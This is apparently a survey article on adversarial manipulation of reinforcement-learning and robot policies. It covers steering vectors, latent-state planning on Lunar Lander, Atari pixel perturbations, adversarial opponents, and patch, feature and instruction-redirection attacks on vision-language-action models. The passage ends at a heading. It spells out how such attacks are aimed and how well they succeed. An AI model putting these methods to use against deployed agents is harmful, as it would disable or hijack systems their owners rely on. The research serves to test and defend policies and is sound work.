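# Adversarial manipulation of hidden representations in reinforcement learning policies

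## Trained policies, hidden representations and kinds of intervention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated vehicle. In most current systems, the agent's decisions come from a neural network. The network turns inputs (camera pixels, sensor readings) into outputs (a steering command, a button press) through several layers of intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations or the hidden representation. A person with the right access can change what the agent does without retraining it by changing those numbers while the network runs. The manipulation is adversarial when that person means the agent to fail or to serve a purpose its owner did not choose.

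### The basic terms, on a simulated lander

In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a simulated spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and should land on a pad at coordinates (0, 0). At each time step the agent receives an *observation* of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the angle, one for the rate of turning, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. It then picks one of four *actions*: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing. A variant of the simulator takes continuous throttle settings instead.

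After each step the simulator computes a *reward*, a single number. The reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine burn subtracts 0.3, and each frame of side-engine burn subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. The run ends when the craft crashes, drifts off the side of the screen or comes to rest, and a total of at least 200 points counts as a solution.

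That total is an example of a *return*. The general definition, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, set out in their survey of the field, is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The lander's score is the case γ = 1. The survey also keeps the *state* of the world apart from the observation, because many agents receive only part of the state.

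A *policy* is a function that maps observations to actions, or to a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights until the expected return is high, after which the weights stay fixed. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from start to end, and the policy's success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task.

Firing the main engine changes the craft's speed and therefore the policy's next observation, forming a closed loop. The policy can correct a bad action one step later, but a bad action can also put the craft in a position that no later burn can correct. Attacks on image classifiers have no counterpart to this, because they are complete after one wrong label.

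### Where the hidden representation sits

An analyst can split a policy network at any layer into an encoder h = f(o), which turns the observation o into a hidden representation h, and a remainder a = g(h), which turns h into an action a. Each choice of layer gives a different f and g.

Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*, trained lander policies with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units and took f to be every layer except the last. In the smaller network, f turns eight input numbers into a vector h of 64 numbers, which the final layer turns into engine commands. The latent space is the 64-dimensional space of all values that h could take. Each layer of such a feed-forward network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that sets negative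 numbers to zero.

A recurrent network carries its hidden representation forward in time, so that hₜ = f(oₜ, hₜ₋₁). A change to h at one step is therefore still present at the next, even if the intervention has stopped. In a feed-forward policy, the change lasts one step, and afterwards only its effects on the environment remain. Memory can also protect a policy, and Schott and colleagues cite work in which recurrent policies withstood corrupted observations better because each decision rests on a sequence of frames rather than one. The usual agents for Atari video games have no recurrent state, but their input is a stack of the last four screens, so a single altered screen stays in the input for four steps.

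A transformer, the architecture behind large language models and many robot policies, has many hidden vectors rather than a single h. It splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu et al., 2026) gives the dimensions for π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot policy that builds on a vision-language model and turns images and an instruction into actions. The component that produces its actions has 18 layers and plans ten actions at a time, each with its own token, refining the plan over ten passes. One decision therefore involves 18 × 10 × 10 = 1,800 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and an intervener could write to any of them. These layers also draw on the image and the instruction, so g has inputs other than h, and information can bypass the point of intervention.

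Researchers have accordingly chosen different sites, so a claim to have "steered the policy's representation" means little unless it names the layer and the tokens. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao and colleagues (2026) record every action token at layer index 11 of π0.5 for one of their steering vectors. For π0-FAST, a related model that generates its actions one token at a time, they use the 2,048-number vector just before the output. Cosmos Policy, a robot policy that predicts future video together with its actions, spreads an action over 196 tokens. Steering one of them would affect only a small part of the action, so Lei and colleagues steer all 196.

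### What an intervention is, and three routes to a changed h

An intervention is a deliberate change to the hidden representation of a running policy whose weights stay fixed. If I stands for the change, the action becomes a = g(I(h)) instead of g(h). The commonest form adds a fixed direction, the steering vector v, with a strength α:

I(h) = h + αv

Lei and colleagues first rescale v to the length of h, so α = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as h at any layer. The main method of Miao and colleagues instead multiplies h by a matrix. Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a linear map to read a feature from the internal state, then add a correction that moves the behaviour toward a target range. Setting the strength to zero restores the original policy.

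Besides writing to h directly, an intervener can change it by falsifying the observation, so that the network computes f(o + η) for some added disturbance η. The intervener can also change the world itself, in which case the sensors correctly measure a different situation. Remman and colleagues did this when they planned engine burns that would bring the lander's h close to a chosen point. Their work belongs here because their optimisation targeted a value of h, even though nobody wrote to the network.

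Schott and colleagues explain why falsifying a policy's observations is a different problem from changing the world it acts in. A false reading doesn't move a craft, so it affects what happens later only if it changes the policy's action at that step, whereas pushing the craft changes what happens later whatever the policy does.

The routes also differ in which values of h they can reach. The small lander network maps eight numbers to 64, so all possible observations, true or false, fill at most an eight-dimensional surface inside the 64-dimensional latent space. Changes to the world reach only the part of that surface that corresponds to physically possible situations. A direct write can set h to any value, including values for which g was never trained to produce sensible outputs. Direct writing is therefore the most powerful route and the most likely to produce off-distribution activations,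 meaning activations unlike any that occurred in training. Changes to the world may produce them too. Remman and colleagues suspect that one of their policies crashed because its training had included no similar situation.

Editing the weights, for example by fine-tuning, changes the policy itself by replacing f or g with a different function. In a feed-forward network, adding a constant vector αv to h has the same effect as changing the next layer's bias, because W(h + αv) + b = Wh + (b + αWv). The practical difference is that the intervener keeps v outside the network, and can scale it freely or remove it between time steps. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) used a gridworld, in which an agent moves on a board of squares, as a test. The steering vector took only 32 stored numbers there, compared with 484 for full fine-tuning and 76 for LoRA, a method that learns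 a compact update to the weights.

Poisoning happens even earlier, during training. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an adversary who tampers with training data from one who manipulates the inputs of a finished model. Corrupting rewards is also a training-time attack, since a finished policy no longer uses its reward function.

Each practice asks for different access, and carrying out a change often takes less than choosing it well.

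| Change | Access needed to make it | Access needed to aim it |
|---|---|---|
| Write to h | Write access to the network while it runs | Recorded activations, or gradients through the network |
| Falsify the observation | A position between sensor and policy, or an object in the sensor's view | The weights, or a substitute policy for the same task |
| Change the world | The ability to act in the environment | For a chosen value of h: the encoder f and a model of how the world responds |
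| Edit the weights | Write access to the stored network | Training examples or a reward for the new behaviour |
| Poison training | Access to data, rewards or simulator before deployment | Some knowledge of the training procedure |

Only direct writes and weight edits strictly require white-box access, the ability to read and sometimes write a policy's weights and activations. Huang and colleagues computed disturbances on a separately trained policy and found that they usually still harmed the target policy, though less than disturbances computed on the target itself. In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) object that many observation attacks implicitly assume the adversary can do more than alter incoming observations. An attack on all four stacked Atari screens at once changes screens the agent has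 already received, which amounts to editing its memory. An adversary positioned between the game and the agent can change only the newest screen.

### Disabling, redirecting and repairing

A separate set of terms is useful for describing what the agent does after an intervention, regardless of how the intervener reaches h. *Disabling* a policy makes it incompetent, so that the lander tumbles, for example. *Redirecting* it leaves it competent but pursuing something else, so that the lander sets down gently a few metres to the left of the pad. *Repairing* it makes it succeed where it would have failed.

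An agent trained to reach a marked square in a maze might, after an intervention, walk to a different square without a wrong turn. Its success rate would be zero, the same as that of an agent that bumps into walls until time runs out. But it would still navigate mazes as well as before, and whoever chose the new square would have a working agent. Success rate on the original task cannot distinguish redirecting an agent from disabling it, so a study that reports only that measure shows only that the policy failed.

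A second measurement, how often the agent reaches the substitute target from a range of starting positions, can distinguish them. The experimenter has to name that target beforehand, because almost any failure can be described as success at some target chosen afterwards. For example, a lander that simply falls could be described as having reached the ground quickly. The target should also require control to reach, with different actions from different starts, which rules out falling. Hovering until time runs out is a less clear case, but it needs constant correction, so a lander that reliably held its height from many starts would count as redirected to hovering, even if hovering is useless to its owner.

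Policies make both kinds of error on their own. Lei and colleagues grouped the 15 simulated tasks on which they tested π0.5 by the dominant type of error. In seven tasks, the robot moved fairly accurately but made the wrong choice. For example, when told to put the alphabet soup in a basket, it often picked the butter after the objects had changed places. In the other eight, the robot chose correctly but executed the task poorly, with objects slipping from its grasp or the gripper getting stuck on a drawer handle. Repairing a policy can therefore mean redirecting a skill it already has or compensating for an unreliable one, and the two may well need different interventions.

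Redirection need not reduce task success either. The gridworld of Poupart and colleagues has two routes to the same goal, so an intervention can change which route the agent prefers while the agent still reaches the goal. They check competence by measuring path length, which would grow if the agent began to wander.

Neither these terms nor the technique depends on who intervenes or why. Hussenot and colleagues ran what they call "helpful" attacks on a DQN, an agent that estimates the return of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They altered each screen of the game Space Invaders very slightly so that the DQN would choose the action that a stronger agent, Rainbow, preferred. The DQN's score rose nearly to Rainbow's average. A saboteur would run the same computation with a worse policy to imitate. "Adversarial" is therefore best kept for the intervener's aim.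 That aim may be simulated, as in adversarial training, which Schott and colleagues survey. Developers attack their own policy while it learns so that it copes better with attacks later.

### Policies trained by reward and policies trained by imitation

Not every policy in this literature was trained with reinforcement learning. The landers of Remman and colleagues were, as were the Atari agents that Huang and colleagues and Hussenot and colleagues attacked. Most VLAs learn by imitation instead. Developers train them to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, without a reward. Lei and colleagues steered a π0.5 policy that was fine-tuned on demonstrations. Poupart and colleagues steered Maia, a chess network that learned to predict the moves of human players at a given rating, including their mistakes.

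Results may not carry over between policies trained on reward and policies trained by imitation, for several reasons. An agent that learns from reward gathers its own training data, including its mistakes, so it gets practice at recovering from them. An imitator learns mostly from situations that a competent demonstrator got into. If both are pushed equally far off course, the imitator may not know how to recover, which would make it easier to disable.

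The contents of h may differ too. Training on reward encourages a network to represent how well the agent is doing, which a DQN's outputs directly estimate, but imitation does not. Lei and colleagues could still distinguish successful from failing rollouts using the activations of π0.5, so the activations contain some information about the outcome, but they warn that a direction that predicts failure does not necessarily control it. VLAs are also far larger than a lander policy, take instructions in words, and inherit much of their representation from earlier training on images and text.

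Even among reward-trained policies, the training method affects susceptibility to attack. Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three algorithms on the same Atari games and found that DQN agents were more susceptible than TRPO and A3C agents. Training by imitation instead of reward is a larger change, so it probably affects susceptibility too, but it is hard to guess by how much or even in which direction. A clean test would train the same network architecture both ways on the same task and apply the same intervention to each policy.

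## Changing the hidden state by acting on the world

Remman and colleagues planned engine burns that brought the lander's hidden state, h, close to a chosen point. The planning program's commands replaced the policy's for part of a flight, and then the policy resumed control. This method moved the same system both from failure to success and from success to failure. Every policy in this section learned by reinforcement learning.

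### Behavioural modes

The starting hypothesis is that a policy tends to perform a specific behaviour whenever h lies in a specific region of its latent space. Remman and colleagues call each pairing of region and behaviour a *behavioural mode*. One region might correspond to free fall and another to braking, so anyone who can move h between them could switch the behaviour.

A weak version of this hypothesis is bound to be true. The last layer computes the action from h alone, so nearby values of h usually give similar actions. The hypothesis is interesting only if the regions also help predict behaviour that lasts many steps, such as landing.

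A latent space of 64 or 128 dimensions is hard to inspect, so the team drew two-dimensional maps of the recorded h vectors with PaCMAP, a method that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*. It pairs every data point with its nearest neighbours, with some "mid-near" points (the second closest of six random draws) and with random points that are not neighbours. It then moves the points around the map to minimise

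L = w₁ Σ d/(10 + d) + w₂ Σ d/(10000 + d) + w₃ Σ 1/(1 + d)

where d is the squared distance between two points on the map, plus one. The sums run over neighbours, mid-near pairs and non-neighbours respectively. The first two terms shrink as a pair comes together and the third shrinks as a pair moves apart. The axes of the finished map have no units, and only the placement of points relative to each other carries information.

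To find a pair of episodes, Remman and colleagues trained policies with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and ran them for 1,000 episodes. They kept policies with a high average return but a low minimum, because these usually land but fail in certain situations. They picked out episodes in which the lander crashed or did not land in time, then looked on the map for a successful episode that began close to the failed one. Planning started from a state in the failed episode and aimed for a target, h*, taken from a later moment of the successful one.

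### Planning toward a hidden representation

Ideally the planner would aim for the whole region that belongs to the desired mode, but nobody knows where its borders are. Remman and colleagues therefore aimed for the single point h*, which they hypothesised to lie inside it. In the notation used so far, the problem is to choose engine commands u₀, …, u_{T−1} that

minimise ‖h* − f(x_T)‖
subject to x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t) and the limits on states and actions

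where x_t is the lander's physical state, F is a model of how it moves and T is the number of steps planned. Only the last state counts toward the objective. The distance is the ordinary Euclidean one in the full latent space, so distortions in the PaCMAP map can affect which episodes the team chose but not what the planner then optimised.

F tracks six quantities: horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the angle and the rate of turning. The main engine pushes along the craft's axis, the side engines push across it, and gravity pulls down. The side engines also turn the craft, with an angular acceleration of c·u₂/I for a constant c and moment of inertia I. These equations leave out the ground and the legs, although the policy also receives two leg-contact flags. The constant c also ignores a known bug in the simulator, listed by the Farama Foundation. The side thrusters shift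 position with the craft's orientation, so the same burn produces a different torque at a different angle. Such errors probably affect a short plan in mid-air less than a long one that ends near the surface.

The solver needs gradients through f, which are difficult to use with ReLU, the most common activation function, because its gradient is zero for negative inputs. The team therefore used policies with two alternatives, LeakyReLU and Mish. Even then, the solver found no solution with exact second derivatives, though it converged to local minima with approximate ones. The team suspects that the problem is close to ill-posed. An outsider attacking an existing ReLU policy might have a harder time.

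The team also removed the simulator's random noise on the main engine and the random push at the start, added a way to place the lander in any chosen state, and let the side engines fire at less than half thrust. Without noise, a given sequence of commands always has the same result, so they could compute a plan once and play it back.

### The four flights

Policy A, with 64 units per hidden layer, averaged a return of 134.9, well below the 200-point mark. Policy B, with 128 units per layer, averaged 206.

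In the first failure, Policy A let the lander drop straight to the ground. Its main-engine command stayed negative throughout, so the engine never fired. The successful episode's starting point is hard to tell apart from the failure's on the map, and the main physical difference was that the craft was less tilted. When the policy began to fire the main engine in the successful episode, h jumped to the opposite corner of the map, and Remman and colleagues took their target from there. The resulting plan fired the main engine to slow the craft and ran the side engine at maximum to reduce the tilt.

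Policy B failed by hovering, cycling through four separate regions of the map without landing. An episode with a similar start ended in a normal landing, and planning toward a point in that episode made the lander land.

The team then ran both pairs in reverse, starting from the successful episode and planning toward the failed one.

| Policy | Direction | Return without intervention | Return with intervention | Result |
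|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failure to success | −115 | +241 | Lands instead of crashing |
| B | Failure to success | −58 | +228 | Lands instead of hovering |
| A | Success to failure | +245 | −116 | Crashes instead of landing |
| B | Success to failure | +233 | −79 | Hovers instead of landing |

The returns cover the whole episode, including the part that the planner flew. They changed by 286 to 361 points, by similar amounts in both directions, but two pairs of episodes are too few to show whether failure is easier to induce than success.

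The reversed hovering case is the most informative of the four. The policy kept the craft in the air but didn't land it, and a better policy presumably could have, so the planner seems to have found a situation that was bad for this policy in particular. A crash proves little by itself, because anyone who controls the engines can crash a lander without using its network.

### What the clusters do and do not show

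A simpler environment makes it easier to judge whether "modes" is the right word for the regions on the map. In an earlier study, *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) examined a policy for Mountain Car, in which a weak car must get out of a valley over the right-hand hill, often by first rolling up the left-hand one to gain energy. The state is two numbers, position and velocity, so every cluster in latent space can be plotted on a two-dimensional graph of physical states.

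They ran the policy from 100 starting states on a grid and recorded the 64 activations of its second-to-last layer. They reduced these to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP, then applied TRACLUS, an algorithm that cuts trajectories where they change sharply and groups similar segments. TRACLUS produced 42 clusters from the reduced data and 17 from the original 64 dimensions.

The number of modes depends heavily on the processing. Remman and Lekkas settled on 13 dimensions by trial and error with a variance threshold, and chose PaCMAP's neighbour setting by looking at which map separated the data most clearly. TRACLUS also labelled many segments as noise, and a second procedure assigned these to the nearest cluster. Remman and Lekkas prefer the finer clustering, but say that further work is needed to explain why PaCMAP helps.

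One of the 17 clusters also contained at least three behaviours: accelerating right while moving right, accelerating left while moving right, and accelerating left while moving left. At least one of the 42 clusters looked mixed too, which Remman and Lekkas attribute to poor decisions by the policy in that part of the state space. That explanation is a bit too convenient, because no cluster can count against the method if uniform clusters support it and mixed ones are blamed on the policy.

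Remman and Lekkas overrode the policy to test whether it was making poor decisions there. From one start, forcing one step of leftward acceleration raised the return from 17 to 22. From another, forcing three steps of rightward acceleration raised it from 37 to 41. Each step subtracts one point from the return in their version of the task, so the car arrived five steps sooner in the first case and four in the second. The policy was slightly wrong in both places, but this would be true however anyone drew the clusters, and Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that knowledge of the task alone could have revealed the flaws.

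Two of the Mountain Car runs began in the same cluster, yet one car drove straight up the right-hand hill and the other went up the left-hand hill first. Similarly, the first pair of lander runs started in the same corner of the map, but one landed and the other crashed. A region can at most indicate what the policy will do next, and what happens after that depends on where the car or lander goes.

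Wang and colleagues warn that dimension reduction, which produces these maps, can show clusters that are not in the data and separate points that are really close. It can also pull distinct groups together when neighbour links are mistaken, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs*. In their example, PaCMAP merged images of six different handwritten digits into two clumps. Two lander episodes that start side by side on a map may therefore have quite different hidden representations. One line of code could check this by measuring the distance between the two vectors directly.

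### Was the hidden representation the cause?

Remman and colleagues conclude that they changed the policy's behavioural mode by bringing h closer to h*. Their plots of the objective support the claim that the planner brought h closer to h*. In the first case, h came much closer than at any time during the failed flight. But it does not follow that this caused the lander to land.

These policies have no memory, so the observation completely determines h. Whenever the planner changed h, it also moved the lander into a better situation, falling more slowly and tilted less, which is roughly what a human pilot would have aimed for. In this experiment, the policy entering its landing mode and the craft reaching a state from which this policy can land are the same event, so no flight can show the effect of one without the other.

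The starting conditions alone can decide the outcome. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, tested a publicly available lander policy from 4 million evenly spaced initial pushes, with fixed terrain and no randomness. Without any intervention in the policy, about 0.5% of the pushes ended in a crash or a flight off the screen, and these failures were concentrated in some parts of the range. A planner that moved the craft out of one of those regions would turn a failure into a success, whatever objective it was minimising.

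The latent objective might still be a better guide than an ordinary one. Research on latent world models, networks that predict future hidden representations so that a planner can compare actions, has examined almost the same objective. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) points out that this objective is justified only when a smaller final distance means a higher probability of reaching the goal. In one test, with a wall between two rooms, a planner that minimised latent distance stopped near the wall, while one that used a learned measure of reachability, with the same start and model, went through the doorway.

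*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three objectives, which gave planning success rates of 26%, 88% and 98%. The objective with 98% success predicted straight-line distance less well than the one with 88% (0.819 against 0.9897), but it planned better because planning depends on how many steps away something is. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) proposes measuring distance as the shortest path through a network of recorded latent points instead of as a straight line through the latent space.

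These encoders learned to support prediction, while the lander's learned to support choosing actions, so the percentages don't carry over to the lander. The underlying worry does, and it may be worse for a policy. Two very different situations that call for the same engine command may have similar hidden representations, because the last layer doesn't have to distinguish them. Getting close to h* could then leave the lander in a situation quite unlike the successful episode. This did not spoil the four flights, which is mildly encouraging, but the team chose these cases and reports no success rate over a wider set of starts.

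### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most obvious missing comparison is with a planner that targets a physical state instead of a hidden one. It would minimise the distance from x_T to x*, the physical state that produced h*, with the same start, horizon, dynamics model and solver. The state variables would need rescaling first because, as the Farama Foundation notes, their units are inconsistent. If this planner rescued as many flights, the latent objective would have added only a way to pick a target. A planner that simply aims for an upright, slow descent would also be worth testing.

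An untrained network would provide another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several popular methods for explaining neural networks produce plausible results even on networks with random weights. A randomly initialised encoder also maps similar lander states to similar vectors, so its map may well show clusters. If planning toward this encoder's representation of x* rescued the lander as often as planning toward the trained encoder's, the learned representation would be unlikely to explain the rescues.

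Running the simulator's hand-written landing program instead of Policy A from the state where the planner stops would show how much of the outcome depends on the physical situation. If the program lands from the states that made Policy A crash, the planner found a weakness of Policy A. If the program crashes as well, the planner had put the craft in a state from which it could not recover.

None of these changes h while holding the world fixed. To do that, an experimenter would restore the same simulator state twice, as *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) does to compare alternative action sequences, and run the policy once normally and once with h shifted toward the landing region. The shift would have to be an offset added to h, so that h could still respond to what the craft was doing. Setting h to h* at every step would not work, because a constant h gives a constant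 engine command and no constant command lands a spacecraft. If the tilted, falling lander then braked and landed, the claim that a mode had been switched would be much stronger. A crash would be harder to interpret, since the offset might have pushed h off-distribution.

Any of these tests should draw its starting points at random from all of a policy's failures and restore the engine noise. Under noise, the craft would drift off a plan computed only once, so the planner would have to recompute it during the flight. The planner would also need a model of the dynamics. Remman and colleagues had an analytical model for the lander, but they note that many more complex environments have none and suggest learning an approximate one. A learned model would add prediction errors to a plan that already depends on where the craft is at its final step.

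## Changing the hidden state through observations and opponents

The lander's hidden state changed because a planner had taken control of the engines. Most adversaries will not have that control, and many will not be able to change the network directly. They can still alter the images a policy receives, or enter its field of view and behave strangely. Both methods change the hidden representation h, and an adversary who knows the encoder can try to produce a particular change.

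The Atari agents and the simulated wrestlers and footballers below were trained with reinforcement learning. The robot policies learned mainly from demonstrations. The last system, LeWorldModel, plans with a learned model and has no trained policy.

### Perturbed observations

In 2017 Huang and colleagues adapted a known attack on image classifiers to trained Atari agents. They assumed that the agent's preferred action was the right one, then computed a small change to the screen that made the agent less likely to choose it. In the notation used so far, an attack on the action chooses a disturbance η to

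maximise D(g(f(o + η)), g(f(o))) subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

where D measures the difference between two actions. The constraint means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255, since an ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels per colour. A limit of 8/255 lets each pixel move by eight levels, or about 3% of the full range.

An attack on a feature leaves out g, the part of the network that turns h into an action:

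maximise D(f(o + η), f(o)) subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

An adversary who wants a particular hidden state h* can instead choose the pixel perturbation η that minimises ‖f(o + η) − h*‖. The lander planner has the same objective but optimises engine burns.

Attacking the action uses the whole pixel budget to change what the agent does, but it requires gradients through the entire network or many queries to it. Attacking a feature requires only the encoder and works with any robot or action format that follows it, but some of the budget may go to changes in h that do not affect the output of g.

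Huang and colleagues altered the agent's observations to change its actions. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001 often cut the agent's return by half or more. That is less than half of one brightness level, so rounding the image to 8 bits would erase the disturbance. An adversary would have to insert it inside the agent's software, after the software converts the image to more precise numbers. For the same total amount of change, altering a few pixels by a lot hurt the agents most. In Pong, the best such disturbance added a fake ball below the real one.

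An obvious defence is to train the agent to withstand such disturbances. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested two methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, which penalise an agent during training if a small disturbance could change its preferred action. Over a wide range of brightness shifts, the specially trained agent's performance collapsed while an ordinary agent's barely fell. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives more robust policies, but the results are mixed. Blurring the screen in the game BankHeist lowered the ordinary agent's normalised score by 98% and the SA-DDQN agent's by less than 1%. Several other changes, such as small rotations, ruined every agent's performance. Evidently, protection against one kind of disturbance only sometimes extends to others.

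*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) describes a later method that looks for the sensitive directions themselves. For each screen, the method computes the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change most quickly weakens the agent's preference for its chosen action. It then finds the single unit vector v that maximises the average of (v · ∇J)² over many screens. The vector has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. Robustly trained agents still had sensitive directions, but these differed from the ordinary agents' and fluctuated far more over time. A developer who retested only the old directions could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent was no longer vulnerable.

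### Opponents that win by being seen

Altering pixels requires access to the victim's inputs. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent could do similar damage just by moving its body. Their victims were simulated robots that had learned two-player games by competing against old versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. They froze each victim's weights and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The new opponent had no access to the victim's weights or activations.

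In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions without ever standing up, while the runner failed to cross open ground.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a constant, typical starting position. This masked runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary. Masking hurt the runner against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way.

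The team also fitted a statistical model to the victim's activations in games against a normal opponent. Activations in games against the adversary were much less likely under this model, so they were off-distribution. But unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to beat the victims. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games, although the victims had not trained against anything like them. The adversary had found particular positions that led the victims to take bad actions, and the unusual activations may be a by-product.

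The attack was weaker in humanoid sumo, where the adversary had less freedom because falling over loses the game. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents did. Humanoid victims, which observe more joints, were easier to attack than four-legged ones.

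Training the victim further against its adversary protected it from that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat the retrained victim. The new adversary won by physically interfering with the victim, which is closer to how the game is supposed to work. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated rounds of training might protect against a range of adversaries.

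### Opponents that read the victim's activations

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) let adversaries read part of the victim's internal state at every step and use it alongside their own view of the game. The adversaries could not write to that state in these games.

The victims were 20 agents for Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of 11. The control was a black-box adversary that saw only the pitch. A second adversary also saw the victim's action probabilities and its value estimate, which predicts the victim's future reward. A third saw the activations of the victim's last hidden layer, and a fourth saw all of these. The value estimate is useful because one side's gain is roughly the other's loss, so the adversary can reverse its sign to estimate its own future reward.

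All three informed adversaries beat the control after 50 million training steps, with p-values of 0.006 or lower. The two that read activations did best, and after 5 million steps they were already doing as well as the control did after 50 million.

It is less clear that the adversaries were exploiting weaknesses specific to the victim. The victim's last hidden layer gives the adversary a compact summary of the pitch from an agent that has already learned to play. Without it, the adversary would have to learn such a summary from pixels. A useful comparison would feed the adversary activations from a different trained agent watching the same match. If learning sped up just as much, the benefit would come from good features rather than from information about this particular victim.

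This method needs access to the model's activations. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually have this access and attackers usually do not, so they present their adversaries mainly as a way to find flaws before deployment.

### Attacks on the features of robot policies

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have large image encoders, which makes them natural targets for feature attacks. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacked OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The attack alters the input image to maximize the angle between its feature vector and that of the original image. It uses the weights of the image encoder and of the layer that passes the encoder's output to the language model, but nothing after that layer.

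| Largest pixel change | Failure rate with random noise | Failure rate with feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24% | 39% |
| 4/255 | 25% | 91% |
| 8/255 | 24% | 100% |

OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time without any disturbance, so noise made almost no difference. The steep rise in the last column is partly an artefact of the optimiser taking more steps at the larger limits. With extra steps, the failure rate at 4/255 also reached 100%.

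These results do not show that attacking features works better than attacking actions. UADA, an earlier attack on OpenVLA's actions, also caused failure every time, using a conspicuous patch with no limit on pixel change. Zhang and colleagues emphasise their attack's speed. Each optimisation step takes 0.06 seconds, while one UADA patch takes about 15 hours to make. But a finished patch works on every frame, whereas their disturbance has to be recomputed for each one.

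Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a visible patch to attack image features. The patch covers about 5% of the image, pushes the image features away from their normal values and disturbs their similarity to the words of the instruction. Averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the failure rate rose from 25% to 100% for OpenVLA, from 3% to 65% for its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and from 15% to 46% for π0. Random patches of the same size gave failure rates of 47%, 14% and 19%. OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which failed less often under attack, also have a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues suspect that varied viewpoints in training help, because their patches tended to look like robot arms, which suggests that the encoder had learned to rely too heavily on the arm's appearance.

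They also tried retraining only OpenVLA's encoder, so that a patched image would give nearly the same features as the clean one while the features of clean images stayed the same. The robot's task failure rate fell from 100% to 66% under their own patch and from 97% to 78% under UADA, and rose by less than two percentage points on clean images. Gleave and colleagues' experience suggests that a fair test of such a defence should include patches designed against the retrained encoder.

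*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) offers some evidence that the change in features is what makes the robot fail. In that study, an attacker designed patches against OpenVLA with a penalty for disturbing the visual features of the robot. As the penalty grew, the attack weakened until it did little more than a patch of random noise. However, any penalty restricts the attacker, so the result would be more convincing if it were compared with an equally strict penalty on other features.

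### Choosing what the robot does instead

The VLA attacks covered so far were designed to disable the robot, but an adversary can also choose a specific behaviour for it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes patches that drive a VLA toward a chosen action whenever they are in view. This gives the adversary more control than disruption does, but it isn't redirection in the sense used here, because the robot makes the same movement wherever it starts.

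*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes much closer. The attack makes small changes to the wording of the instruction, which is part of a VLA's observation, but leaves the command recognisable. In one example, the altered destination word reaches the model as the fragments "st", "a", "o" and "ve", and the robot heads for a different destination. At most steps, its actions resembled those of the same policy carrying out the alternative task, even in situations that its own earlier actions had created.

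Unlike the lander work, that study also changed h while the world stayed the same. The researchers kept the observation fixed, restored individual hidden vectors to their values under the original instruction, and measured how the first planned actions changed. They traced the redirection to the vectors that represent the destination. However, the test covers only the start of a plan, not a whole rollout.

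### How changes to actions add up

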